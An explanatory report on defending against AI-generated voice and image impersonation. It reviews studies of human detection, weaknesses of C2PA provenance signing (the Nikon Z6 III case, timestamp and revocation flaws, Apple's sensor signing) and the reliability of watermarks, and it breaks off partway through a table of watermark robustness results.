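# Signed provenance, watermarks and personal data minimisation as defences against synthetic impersonation

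## How synthetic impersonation works and where it can be stopped

Synthetic impersonation is the use of generated voice, image, video or text to pass as a particular real person. People have doctored recordings for decades, but generative models made it cheap and quick, and they need only a little material from the person being copied. Fraudsters use the copies to obtain money, harassers use them to humiliate the people depicted, and political operatives use them to make candidates appear to say things they never said.

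Three defences recur in the debate. Signed provenance gives an authentic recording a cryptographically signed record of its origin and any later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the open standard for these records. Watermarking makes the generator hide a signal in its output that a matching detector can read. Data minimisation, also called privacy hygiene, means individuals publish less of the material an impersonator needs. Each defence interferes with an impersonation at a different point, so it helps to break an impersonation into steps first.

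### The five steps of an impersonation

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, name three parties behind it: a political consultant, a magician who made the audio for $150, and Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls. The magician used ElevenLabs, a service that sells voice cloning from $5 a month. The consultant was later fined $6 million and Lingo Telecom $1 million.

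In such a scheme, the impersonator first collects recordings of the person, and often personal details about the person or the target. A model then generates the copy. The copy has to reach the target through some channel, and the target has to believe it and act on it. The table compares the robocall with a "distress" call, in which a fraudster phones a parent in the cloned voice of a son or daughter.

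| Step | Robocall to many voters | Distress call to one parent | Defence that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Public recordings of a president | Clips from social media, names of relatives | Data minimisation |
| Generating | Commercial cloning service | Any cloning tool | Watermark, if the generator inserts one |
| Delivering | One recording, sent to thousands of phones | A single phone call | Watermark, if the carrier or platform looks for it |
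| Being believed | Voters recognise the voice | The parent recognises the voice | Signed provenance; watermark, if a label reports it |
| Acting | Staying at home on polling day | Sending money | None of the three directly |

Data minimisation could have done nothing for Biden, whose voice is on countless public recordings. It can do more for a private person, and it also has some effect at the last step, because a request for money is more convincing from a caller who knows personal details such as the dog's name. Watermarking works only if the generator inserts the signal and somebody downstream checks for it. Signed provenance adds a signature to authentic media and does nothing to the fake, so it helps only where the audience expects a signature. Other obstacles at the last step include a bank that delays a transfer or a parent who hangs up and calls back.

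How well the defences work also depends on how many people the fake reaches. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes bogus investment clubs that promote themselves on social media with generated videos of celebrities and chief executives. Thousands of people may see the same file. It passes through platforms that could scan it, a doubtful viewer can wait a day before investing, and one published correction can warn everyone. In a distress call, one frightened person hears the voice once and has perhaps a few minutes to decide. Usually no file remains to inspect, and no platform stands between the caller and the target to display a label. Video calls, including the one that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million, are also live contact of this kind. The Biden robocall falls in between, since it was a single recording sent to a mass audience over a channel that could not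 display labels.

### Basic terms

A camera saves a news photograph as a file containing the picture and its metadata, which is information about the picture such as the time it was taken and the device used. Software can delete the metadata without changing the pixels.

To sign the file, the camera first computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every part of the data. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The camera then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number stored on the device, to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this file and that the signed data have not changed since. Because a public key is only a long number and doesn't identify its owner, the person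 checking also needs a certificate, a statement signed by an issuer they already trust that the key belongs to a particular camera maker or newsroom. The signature and certificate do not show whether the scene in front of the lens was genuine.

A watermark consists of slight changes to pixels, sound or word choice that people do not notice but software can detect. Because these changes are part of the content itself, they can survive copying that strips the metadata. Whoever controls the generator decides whether a fake carries a watermark. With an open-weight model, the user has that control, because the developer has published the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and anyone can download them, run the model privately and leave out the watermarking step. Barrington and colleagues see the same weakness in commercial services, since scammers can move to one that does not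 watermark.

### What the complaint figures count

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the roughly one million complaints it received that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for $30 million, and distress calls for a little over $5 million. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million. The breakdown by type of crime is rough, because the entries in the FBI's tables add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

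These figures measure synthetic impersonation badly, and the true losses from it could be higher or lower than $893 million. A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That includes chatbots that write romance-scam messages and invented profiles that copy no real person. As worded, it would also include a complaint about a fraudulent "AI trading" product that involved no generated media. The figures also miss victims who never suspected a clone and so had no reason to mention one. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise the extent to which AI may be involved. Other victims never complain; AARP, the American organisation for older people, notes that fraud often goes unreported.

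Dollar losses also leave out much of the harm. The FBI's tables show 763 AI-related complaints of harassment or stalking, with combined losses of $1.4 million, but that sum reflects almost nothing of what happened to those people. A voter who stayed at home because of the robocall lost no money and would not appear in the loss figures.

### Whether people can tell a copy from the original

Researchers have tested many times whether listeners and viewers can reliably spot a fake, most thoroughly for voices. If people could do so, the fourth step would need no intervention and elaborate technical defences would be hard to justify.

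Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs and recruited listeners online for two tests. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not know that some voices might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. The median listener gave that answer for only 11% of the pairs with two different but similar-sounding people, so listeners were not simply agreeing to everything. In the second test, 300 other listeners judged whether individual clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Farid, one of the three researchers, has a stake in alternatives to detection by ear. He disclosed in the paper's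 2024 preprint that he co-founded a company that detects AI-generated content and sits on the C2PA's steering committee.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both repeat the 80% figure from the same experiment. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger and newer study, reports a lower figure. It collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 American public figures, using a different commercial cloning system. Listeners matched a clone to its source speaker in 59% of responses, but they matched two real recordings of the same speaker in only 69%. People sound different from one interview to the next, and most of these listeners could not name the speaker. Barrington and colleagues drew their clips from prompts that each speaker recorded through the same web application, which probably made genuine pairs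 easier to match. In both studies, clones did somewhat worse than genuine recordings, but the gap is too small for a listener's sense that a voice is slightly off to be strong evidence of cloning.

Errors about real voices matter as much as missed fakes. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 human voices and 40 clones of them to 50 British listeners, who labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference within the range of chance. Another 50 listeners heard the same 40 human recordings mixed with generic synthetic voices, which copied nobody and were easier to spot. This group labelled 81% of the real recordings as human. Nothing about those recordings had changed except the company they kept. (Lavan and colleagues had cleaned breaths and hesitations out of all the clips, which may have removed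 useful cues.)

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) found a similar pattern over time. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game, with fakes from 138 speech systems, and compared them with a 2021 round of the same game. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, against 72.9% in 2021, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong attribute the fall to growing distrust. The mix of clips also changed between the two rounds, which may explain some of the fall, and Müller has an affiliation with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. But Lavan and colleagues found the same kind of shift with identical recordings, which makes the distrust explanation more believable. Players did worse than their average on fakes from commercial systems, which fraudsters can rent, catching 61.3% of them.

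Practice does not help much. Players of the game scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, although those who kept playing may have been better to begin with. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make their judgments more accurate. The literature review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) does include one study in which training sessions improved performance. In a large share of the studies it reviews, accuracy was between 60% and 80%, and in a few it was well below chance.

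Nearly all of these listeners were judging strangers or celebrities, which limits how far the evidence applies to distress calls, because a mother knows her son's voice far better than that. Earlier research reviewed by Tang and Groh found that listeners who know a voice are better at recognising two recordings as the same speaker. They may not be better at rejecting a good clone, however, and the nearest evidence, which is on faces, is discouraging. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had ChatGPT produce new pictures of 100 celebrities and showed them, mixed with real photographs, to 115 people. Participants identified about 32% of the synthetic pictures, and their overall accuracy was 52%, no better than guessing. Knowing a celebrity's face well made them more willing to accept real photographs but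 did not help them catch fakes, and if anything they caught slightly fewer.

Giving people known authentic photographs for comparison did help. When Kramer and colleagues placed two photographs labelled as real on either side of the doubtful one, a new group of 127 participants caught 56% of the fakes, which is still poor but a large improvement.

The best new generators have ended video's advantage as the safer medium, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes combined video, audio and text as easier to detect than text or audio alone. In the human study in *DF26* (2026), viewers identified only 25.2% of the clips from LTX 2.3, the hardest generator to detect, as fake, and they also called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake. Rates this close are what one would expect if the fakes carried no visible evidence.

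Laboratory tests make detection easier because listeners know there is a task and have nothing else to worry about. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used slightly more realistic material, the opening lines of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, which human speakers and AI voices read from identical scripts. Accuracy was 37.5%. The study had 22 participants and used generic voices instead of clones, so it is weak evidence about impersonation, but it gives little reason to trust listeners to detect AI voices. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, because listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. They tested this on recordings, and their follow-up with 30 listeners could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

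Software detects cloned voices better than people do. Müller and Choong's detector scored 94.5% on the clips in their game, though it dropped to about 84% on two of the newer families of speech model. Even the higher figure is too low for screening phone calls. If one call in a thousand used a clone and the detector erred 5.5% of the time on both real and cloned voices, it would raise about 58 false alarms for every clone it caught. Most forensic tools also work on a finished recording, as Barrington and colleagues point out, and by then the parent may already have sent the money.

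## How signed provenance works and where its guarantees end

Signed provenance marks the genuine recording, so it does not depend on anyone spotting a fake. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content". Its standard lets cameras, editing programs and AI generators attach those facts to a file in a signed bundle called a manifest. These records are publicly called Content Credentials.

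### One photograph, from the camera to the checking tool

In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a provenance system for press photographs, initially for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system works with two Canon cameras and issues certificates, adds timestamps and checks the results.

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera turns the sensor's readings into an image file. Its software then writes statements, which the standard calls assertions. They record that a camera captured the picture and give the camera's model, the time and perhaps the location. The software also computes a hash of the file. The manifest will be stored in the same file and cannot contain a hash of itself, so the software skips that range of bytes, records which range it skipped, and stores the hash as another assertion. The standard also allows software to skip other ranges,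 which is a weakness.

Next the software hashes each assertion and collects the hashes in a short list called the claim, which the camera signs with its private key. This signature protects every assertion, because changing one would change its hash, which would then no longer match the claim. The camera adds its certificate and usually a timestamp from an independent server. The server receives a hash of the signed data and returns a signed note of the time, which shows that the data existed by then. Together these make up the manifest, which the camera saves inside the photograph's file.

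When a picture editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the photograph, the pixels change and the camera's hash no longer matches the file. An editing program that follows the standard checks the camera's manifest, then writes a new one. The new manifest lists the edits, contains the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", and carries a hash of the edited file and a signature made with the editing program's own key. Anyone can still verify the camera's signature on the camera's statements, but a reader who has only the edited file cannot check the camera's hash against the original pixels. That reader has to rely on the editing program for the link between the two versions, unless the newspaper keeps the original and will show it.

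An editing program that ignores the standard breaks the chain, because it either deletes the manifest or leaves one whose hash no longer matches. Many platforms also delete manifests on upload, and C2PA acknowledges that the standard offers no protection against complete removal. (A watermark can sometimes lead a checking tool back to the lost manifest.)

A reader can check the picture by uploading it to a public checking site. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, such a tool verifies the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a trust list, and hashes the file again to compare the result with the stored hash. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two good outcomes. "Valid" means that the manifest and the file are intact, and "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's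 trust list. The difference matters because anyone can create a certificate in any name, and a signature made with it will be mathematically correct.

The tool may also find no credentials. C2PA advises people to treat such files cautiously, but most genuine photographs have no credentials either. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signing spreads, and worry that this could undermine trust in footage such as human rights abuses filmed by bystanders with ordinary phones.

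### What a valid result proves

A "Trusted" result establishes that the holder of a key with a listed certificate signed the manifest, and that nobody has changed the protected bytes since. Everything else in the manifest is a statement by the signer, and Young and colleagues note that these statements are not necessarily accurate. For example, a camera with a wrong clock will sign the wrong time. The signer is also often a camera app or a manufacturer, so readers may not learn from the result who took the picture, and naming that person would raise privacy problems.

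The signature also does not show that the scene was real. A lookalike can pose as the candidate, and a photographer can stage an event or give a true picture a false caption. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) distinguish provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which concerns whether the content truthfully represents events. They complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes blurred this distinction.

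An accurate edit history can still mislead viewers. Young and colleagues describe a reversal attack, which makes authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. In their example, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly signs a statement that AI modified part of the picture, and a viewer who sees only a short notice saying so may dismiss a real event as a fabrication. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show a thumbnail of the original and mark the region that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit mattered.

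Signing helps only where the audience expects a signature. A campaign can therefore protect its own announcements by signing all of them, but it cannot make people expect a signature on a clip that a waiter supposedly recorded at a private dinner, and a damaging fake is quite likely to take that form. C2PA's standard covers images, audio and video files, documents and live video streams, but an ordinary phone call has no manifest to check.

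### Conformance and assurance levels

The trust list is only as reliable as the process for getting on it. C2PA opened a conformance programme on 4 June 2025 to assess products that create manifests, products that check them (validators), and authorities that issue certificates. C2PA reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Vendors outside the programme can still attach manifests and declare their own compliance with the specification.

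The programme also grades how well a product protects its key and its signing software. C2PA calls these grades assurance levels, and Level 2 is the highest it has defined so far. The signing certificate can reflect the level, so a checking tool could in principle treat a photograph from a hardened phone differently from a file signed on an ordinary laptop. But in January 2026 there was no guidance on how tools should display the difference. Young and colleagues expect platforms to handle it differently, with some showing the level and others hiding manifests with a low level, and they expect this to confuse the public.

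### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that made the Z6 III its first camera with C2PA signing. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Z6 III, found a fault in one of its shooting modes that let him obtain a valid signature on a picture from a camera without a certificate. Nikon confirmed a technical problem on 4 September and suspended the service.

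PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then used AI to make an image of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an airliner, and his Z6 III signed it. The signed file contained an exact digital copy of the AI image, and checking tools accepted it.

Suspending the service prevented new users from installing certificates, but existing users could keep signing as long as they did not connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud service, which would have removed the certificate. Later in September, Nikon told its registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It wrote that the credentials on pictures they had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so even photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof.

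Revocation should at least have stopped the pug image from passing as a photograph. The standard checking software could check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but this check was off by default. When Horshack turned it on, his signed images failed, as they should. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking tool, to turn the check on by default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

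Months later Golaszewski and colleagues put the case to two validators that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and the other, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (The researchers say that more than six months had passed, which fits Nikon's September email better than the November 2025 date they give for the revocation.)

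### The security analysis of April 2026

The Nikon result was one of four worked examples in what Golaszewski and colleagues call the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the eleven researchers are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. They tested real validators and used formal methods, describing C2PA's protocols mathematically and searching for sequences of events that would break the intended guarantees. The full paper covers version 2.2 of the specifications and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. An accompanying summary extends the criticism of the specifications to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

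The researchers read the specifications as making only two security claims: that validators can detect tampering with the manifest, and that they can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. They add three goals that they think any such system needs. The signing device and the validator should agree on the time of signing, validators that use the same version and trust lists should agree with one another, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. They attribute the faults to how the specifications combine the underlying cryptography and to what the specifications leave optional, not to the cryptography itself.

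Timestamps are one example. The independent server's timestamp refers to the signed data, which contains no reference to the timestamp. Somebody can therefore replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. The researchers did this with an image, and a validator displayed the altered date without any warning. Some validators accepted conflicting timestamps as valid. A properly run server will not date a file earlier than the moment it receives it, so the obvious use of this weakness is to make an old picture look recent, which requires no AI and is already a familiar trick with photographs of wars and floods.

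The finding about revocation has the widest consequences. An issuer is supposed to revoke a certificate once it learns that an attacker can misuse the key, but C2PA made checking for revocation optional, and the researchers found that this undermines all five goals. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because the only method it permits is for the validator to ask the issuer about one particular certificate, which reveals something about which file a person is looking at. The validator would reveal much less by downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it locally, but C2PA expressly forbids such lists. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA thus prohibits the more private method and then cites privacy as grounds for not requiring the other one. Their argument seems right, and web browsers have long had to deal with the same problem.

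Other images besides the Nikon one also produced contradictory results. The same picture could be valid in one tool and invalid in another, and tools could give different results on whether AI had generated it. The researchers blame missing information, such as the version of the specification that a manifest follows, and rules for validators that are too loose. An impersonator can exploit this without forging anything, because if two official-looking tools give different results for a video, supporters and opponents of the person in it can each quote the one they prefer.

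Attackers can also change the bytes that the hash skips without invalidating the signature. C2PA allows software to store information such as GPS coordinates there so that a photographer can later delete a sensitive location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores its GPS data this way. The researchers changed the location in a photograph from that phone, and a conforming validator showed the false location with no sign that anything was wrong. They propose additional signatures as a safer way to permit such deletions.

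Six months later, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an image that exploited the same feature. It shows the winning numbers of a lottery draw on 28 August 2026 but carries a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. A public checking site validated it. The timestamp server had worked as advertised, and the fault lay in the unprotected ranges. Because timestamps can also be replaced, a date in a validated manifest may be too early or too late.

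The certificates behind credentials also expire, and some signed media became unverifiable within months. The researchers cite an image from a pilot programme of the Arizona Secretary of State, the office that runs the state's elections. The image validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US federal law requires election officials to keep certain records for 22 months and sets a two-year retention period for political advertisements. A signature that expires sooner is of little use in a later dispute over whether an official made a recorded statement.

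According to Golaszewski and colleagues, certification under the conformance programme rests largely on what vendors report about their own products, nobody examines the source code or tests the functions, and the programme sets no security requirements for validators. Certification would therefore show less than a buyer might assume.

They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses, including financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence. For journalism this seems too sweeping. If a newsroom issues its own certificates, keeps the original files and knows its photographers, it can use signatures to catch tampering between the stadium and the picture desk, regardless of what a public website reports. The warning fits better when a stranger has only the file and a validator's result.

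### What C2PA has answered and changed

C2PA published its deployment guidance in July 2026, three months after the researchers' analysis. It does not discuss the analysis in the guidance, but its description of the conformance programme contradicts their account. According to C2PA, a pass is "an independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum bar of security, and products must demonstrate correctness before they are listed. The programme may have tightened since version 0.1, which the full paper examined. But two listed validators returned opposite results for the pug, which is hard to reconcile with the assured interoperability that C2PA promises in the guidance.

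In its guidance, C2PA acknowledges that the programme is relatively new and warns buyers that embedded credentials can disappear. It recommends combining them with watermarks and fingerprints because no single technique is sufficient.

The specifications have changed a little. Version 2.3, from January 2026, lets manufacturers obtain certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is. Young and colleagues consider this necessary to keep weakly protected devices from damaging the reputation of the rest. Version 2.3 also includes some of the changes suggested by Golaszewski and colleagues, as does the Pixel 10 Pro. They think version 2.4, which followed in April, addresses none of their concerns. They still want mandatory revocation checks, timestamps that nobody can swap, consistent validators, protection for the whole file and independent security audits. None of these measures requires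 new cryptography, so later versions could include most of them.

### Why the camera needs secure hardware

A perfect specification would not have prevented the Nikon forgery, because Horshack got the camera itself to sign an image that its sensor had never recorded, without stealing the key. A signature can show that an image came from the lens only if the device keeps its key secret and uses it only to sign what the sensor records.

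Signing is much easier to secure in a data centre than on a personal device. When a company's AI generator signs its output in the cloud, professional administrators with an interest in honest operation control the software and the keys. A camera or laptop belongs to someone who may want to cheat. Young and colleagues point out that most personal computer operating systems let the owner replace or modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program on the device from using it.

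Microsoft co-founded C2PA, yet its staff conclude that high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline device adds the provenance, and that trustworthy capture requires secure enclaves in the hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a device that runs its own code and holds its own keys, out of reach of other programs and ideally of the owner. They propose that the enclave store the signing key and assemble and sign the manifest. The path from the sensor to the enclave also needs protection, because if an attacker can insert a false picture there, the enclave will give it a valid signature.

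How feasible this is depends on the device. Young and colleagues consider personal computers especially hard, since most applications would need substantial redesign. They call the problem "relatively tractable" on current phones, because Android and iOS can detect many forms of tampering by the owner and report cryptographically whether the expected signing software is running. The high-end cameras that news organisations buy may contain secure chips, which cheap cameras generally lack.

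That judgement was too optimistic about phones already on sale. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image that validates as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app held Assurance Level 2, the highest grade, which Google had said no mobile app outside Android could reach. Buchanan argues that no realistic patch can fully repair the phones people already own. An impersonator with ordinary skills may still find it easier to post an unsigned fake than to forge such a signature. The extra work would not deter a government or a well-funded political operation, to which a false picture with a real camera maker's signature would be worth far more.

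On 9 September 2026, Apple announced Reference Image, an optional camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that moves signing closer to the image sensor. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that it relies on a new sensor in the main camera. The fullest account is Gregory's *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). Gregory has worked on trusted-capture tools for more than a decade and on C2PA's assessment of possible harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

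Each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line, and the private key never leaves the sensor. In the new mode, the sensor signs its raw readings and an earliest possible time of capture before they leave the chip. The phone's security chip signs the accompanying metadata, and a latest possible time of capture is added shortly afterwards. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative". If the owner later wants to use it as proof, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check that the sensor and the phone belong together, do the minimum processing needed to produce a viewable picture, and sign that picture with an Apple signature that is the same for every user. The owner can freely edit the ordinary version of the photograph, and the signed picture will still show what the sensor recorded.

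Other software on the phone therefore has far less opportunity to insert a false picture before signing. Apple also runs a private AI model over the raw data to check whether it looks like real sensor output, and it can revoke every image from a sensor whose output drifts too far from what is physically plausible. Gregory calls it the most reliable capture method so far, but it concentrates trust in one company. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes it as a move away from C2PA, and developers objected that its promise of anonymity depends on Apple's own cloud. As announced, it covers only photographs, so people cannot yet use it to counter fakes of their voice or moving image.

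### A camera pointed at a screen

Sensor-level signing does little to stop an old trick in which an impersonator displays a synthetic picture on a good screen and photographs it. The sensor records the light from the screen and signs the result. The hash matches, the key and certificate are valid, and nobody has tampered with the phone. A validator that reports a genuine camera capture is correct, because a camera did capture that light at that time. Better cryptography cannot help because every cryptographic statement in the file is true.

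Filming a screen works the same way for video, and playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a signing microphone would work for audio. Before Apple's launch, Buchanan predicted that a well-integrated Apple system would push attackers towards such optical methods. InfoQ reports that developers raised the same objection as soon as Apple published its design.

Physical evidence can help identify a photographed screen, which may show a faint pattern from the display's pixels, reflections on the glass, or a scene that is all at one distance from the lens. Makers of specialist capture apps have looked for such recaptured images for some time. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis does so too. Such a check estimates a likelihood, so it will miss some fakes and wrongly reject some genuine pictures, and better displays will make it harder.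 The system therefore still relies on a detector to decide whether a real person stood in front of the lens, although this detector can use raw sensor data.

The signature still limits what an impersonator can claim. If the capture times are accurate, a picture of a screen taken today cannot pass as a photograph from last year, and Apple can revoke a sensor that it catches producing fakes. A newsroom can check further, because it knows who was carrying the camera and can ask for the frames taken before and after. When an anonymous account posts a signed picture of a politician, viewers learn that a genuine camera recorded it, but they still have to find out whether the camera was pointed at the politician or at a screen.

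## How watermarks in generated media work and fail

Watermarks are added to synthetic files rather than genuine ones. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) calls a watermark the functional opposite of a digital signature. A signature should break as soon as anyone alters the file, whereas a watermark on AI output should remain detectable after considerable alteration. A watermark therefore cannot show that a file is unchanged, and it will often remain in a picture after someone has repainted part of it.

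### How a detector finds the mark

To recognise its generator's pictures later, a company can train two neural networks together. The encoder slightly changes a finished picture's pixels so that they carry a string of bits, and the decoder tries to read the bits back. During training, software crops, compresses or recolours the picture before it reaches the decoder, so the networks learn to hide the bits in a way that survives such damage. A limit on visible change stops the encoder from printing the message across the picture. Designers have to compromise on how strict to make this limit, because a more visible mark is easier to detect and can hold more bits.

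*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google adds its SynthID watermark to images after generating them, so that one detector can cover all its image models, including future ones. The decoder gives one score for whether a mark is present and separately recovers the hidden bits, which can identify the model or customer. The version Google offers to partners hides 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image.

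For most speech watermarks, an embedding network adds a faint signal to the finished recording, and a detector network checks for it. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signal is often 20 to 30 decibels quieter than the speech, or between a hundredth and a thousandth of the speech's power.

Other designs build the mark into the generator. *The Stable Signature* (2023) retrains the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels, so that every picture carries the provider's own bit string. To test a picture, the provider extracts a string from it and counts how many bits match its own.

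### How often an unmarked file passes

The decoder also extracts a bit string from unmarked pictures, and some of those bits will match the watermark by chance. *The Stable Signature* and the more recent *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) both treat each bit from an unmarked picture as a fair coin toss. Under that assumption, an unmarked picture would match 50 bits of a 100-bit watermark on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

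If the provider requires at least 75 matches, the chance of a false alarm is the number of sequences of 100 tosses with 75 or more heads, divided by 2¹⁰⁰, the number of possible sequences. This is about 2.8 in ten million, so a platform that checked a billion unmarked files would wrongly flag about 280.

A threshold of 80 would cut this to less than one false alarm per billion, but the detector would miss more marked files damaged by editing. If each watermark bit in a damaged file has an 80% chance of surviving, the file passes a threshold of 75 about 91% of the time and a threshold of 80 only 56% of the time.

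The coin-toss assumption underestimates false alarms because, as Gowal and colleagues point out, bits usually do not behave like fair coins. Even simple dependence between bits makes a large difference. If the matches came in pairs, so that the 100 bits amounted to 50 independent tosses, a threshold of 75 would produce about 150,000 false alarms per billion files instead of 280.

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, measured how far real false-alarm rates depart from advertised ones. Many schemes guarantee a low rate only on average over all the secret keys a provider could have drawn (in a bit-matching scheme, the key is the provider's bit string). But a provider draws one key and uses it for everything. If 90% of keys never flagged a genuine file and the other 10% flagged one in ten, the average false-alarm rate would be 1%, but a provider with a bad key would have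 a rate of 10%. The researchers tried 1,000 keys per scheme at an advertised rate of 1%, and the worst rates exceeded 40%. Their examples are Stable Signature on screenshots of web pages and Google's text watermark on Python code. A likely reason for the first is that the decoder extracts similar bits from most screenshots, so a provider whose string happens to resemble those bits would wrongly flag many screenshots.

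Google avoids the coin-toss assumption by setting its threshold from a sample of files known to be unmarked. This helps only if the files submitted later resemble the sample. Dao and colleagues tested this approach on SynthID's text watermark and found that on Python code, which differed from the sample, every key exceeded the advertised false-positive rate. They did not test Google's image detector, but the same objection applies to it in principle. For schemes whose guarantee holds on average over keys, Dao and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence before flagging a file, though this would miss some marked files.

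Published benchmarks also use much looser thresholds than the one in the calculation above. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Gowal and colleagues use, a billion unmarked files would produce a million false alarms. Some would be genuine recordings, and the people in them would have to explain why a detector flagged the recordings as synthetic.

### Image marks under editing and attack

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs, using 30 ordinary edits such as crops, rotations, filters and compression. The detector found 99.98% of the marks after edits of random strength, and 99.72% at the greatest strength they considered reasonable. Seven rival detectors found between 66% and 91% after edits of random strength. Geometric edits, such as crops and rotations, did the most damage to several rivals. One found almost all its marks after noise and compression,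 but only about a quarter after geometric edits. Google's staff ran this comparison with edits they had selected while developing SynthID, which may have favoured it, but the gap is large.

Watermarks are less likely to survive editing with AI, because the tool may redraw the whole picture instead of adjusting its pixels. Google made SynthID robust against some weak AI editing tools. Young and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which diffusion-based editing broke watermarks designed to survive conventional distortions. Someone who uses AI to tidy up a generated picture may therefore erase its watermark accidentally.

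Deliberate attacks remove watermarks even more effectively. *MarkNull* (2026) describes attacks on Google's deployed image watermark, tested on 20 generated pictures with Gemini's verification feature as the detector. The watermark withstood one standard attack but suffered a "catastrophic failure" under the more advanced ones. The sample is small, but other results agree. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 removal contest as evidence that near-perfect removal is possible with minimal loss of quality. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that adding a second watermark can erase the first, giving whoever marked the picture last the better claim to have made it.

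Gowal and colleagues at Google write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make the important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. That may be enough to stop someone who wants thousands of unwatermarked pictures for fake profiles, but it is less likely to stop a political operative who needs only one.

### Speech marks under editing and attack

O'Reilly and colleagues applied 28 kinds of processing to 200 five-second clips of speech, each watermarked by five methods. The table shows the percentage of watermarks that the detectors still found, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

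| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Opus compression | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
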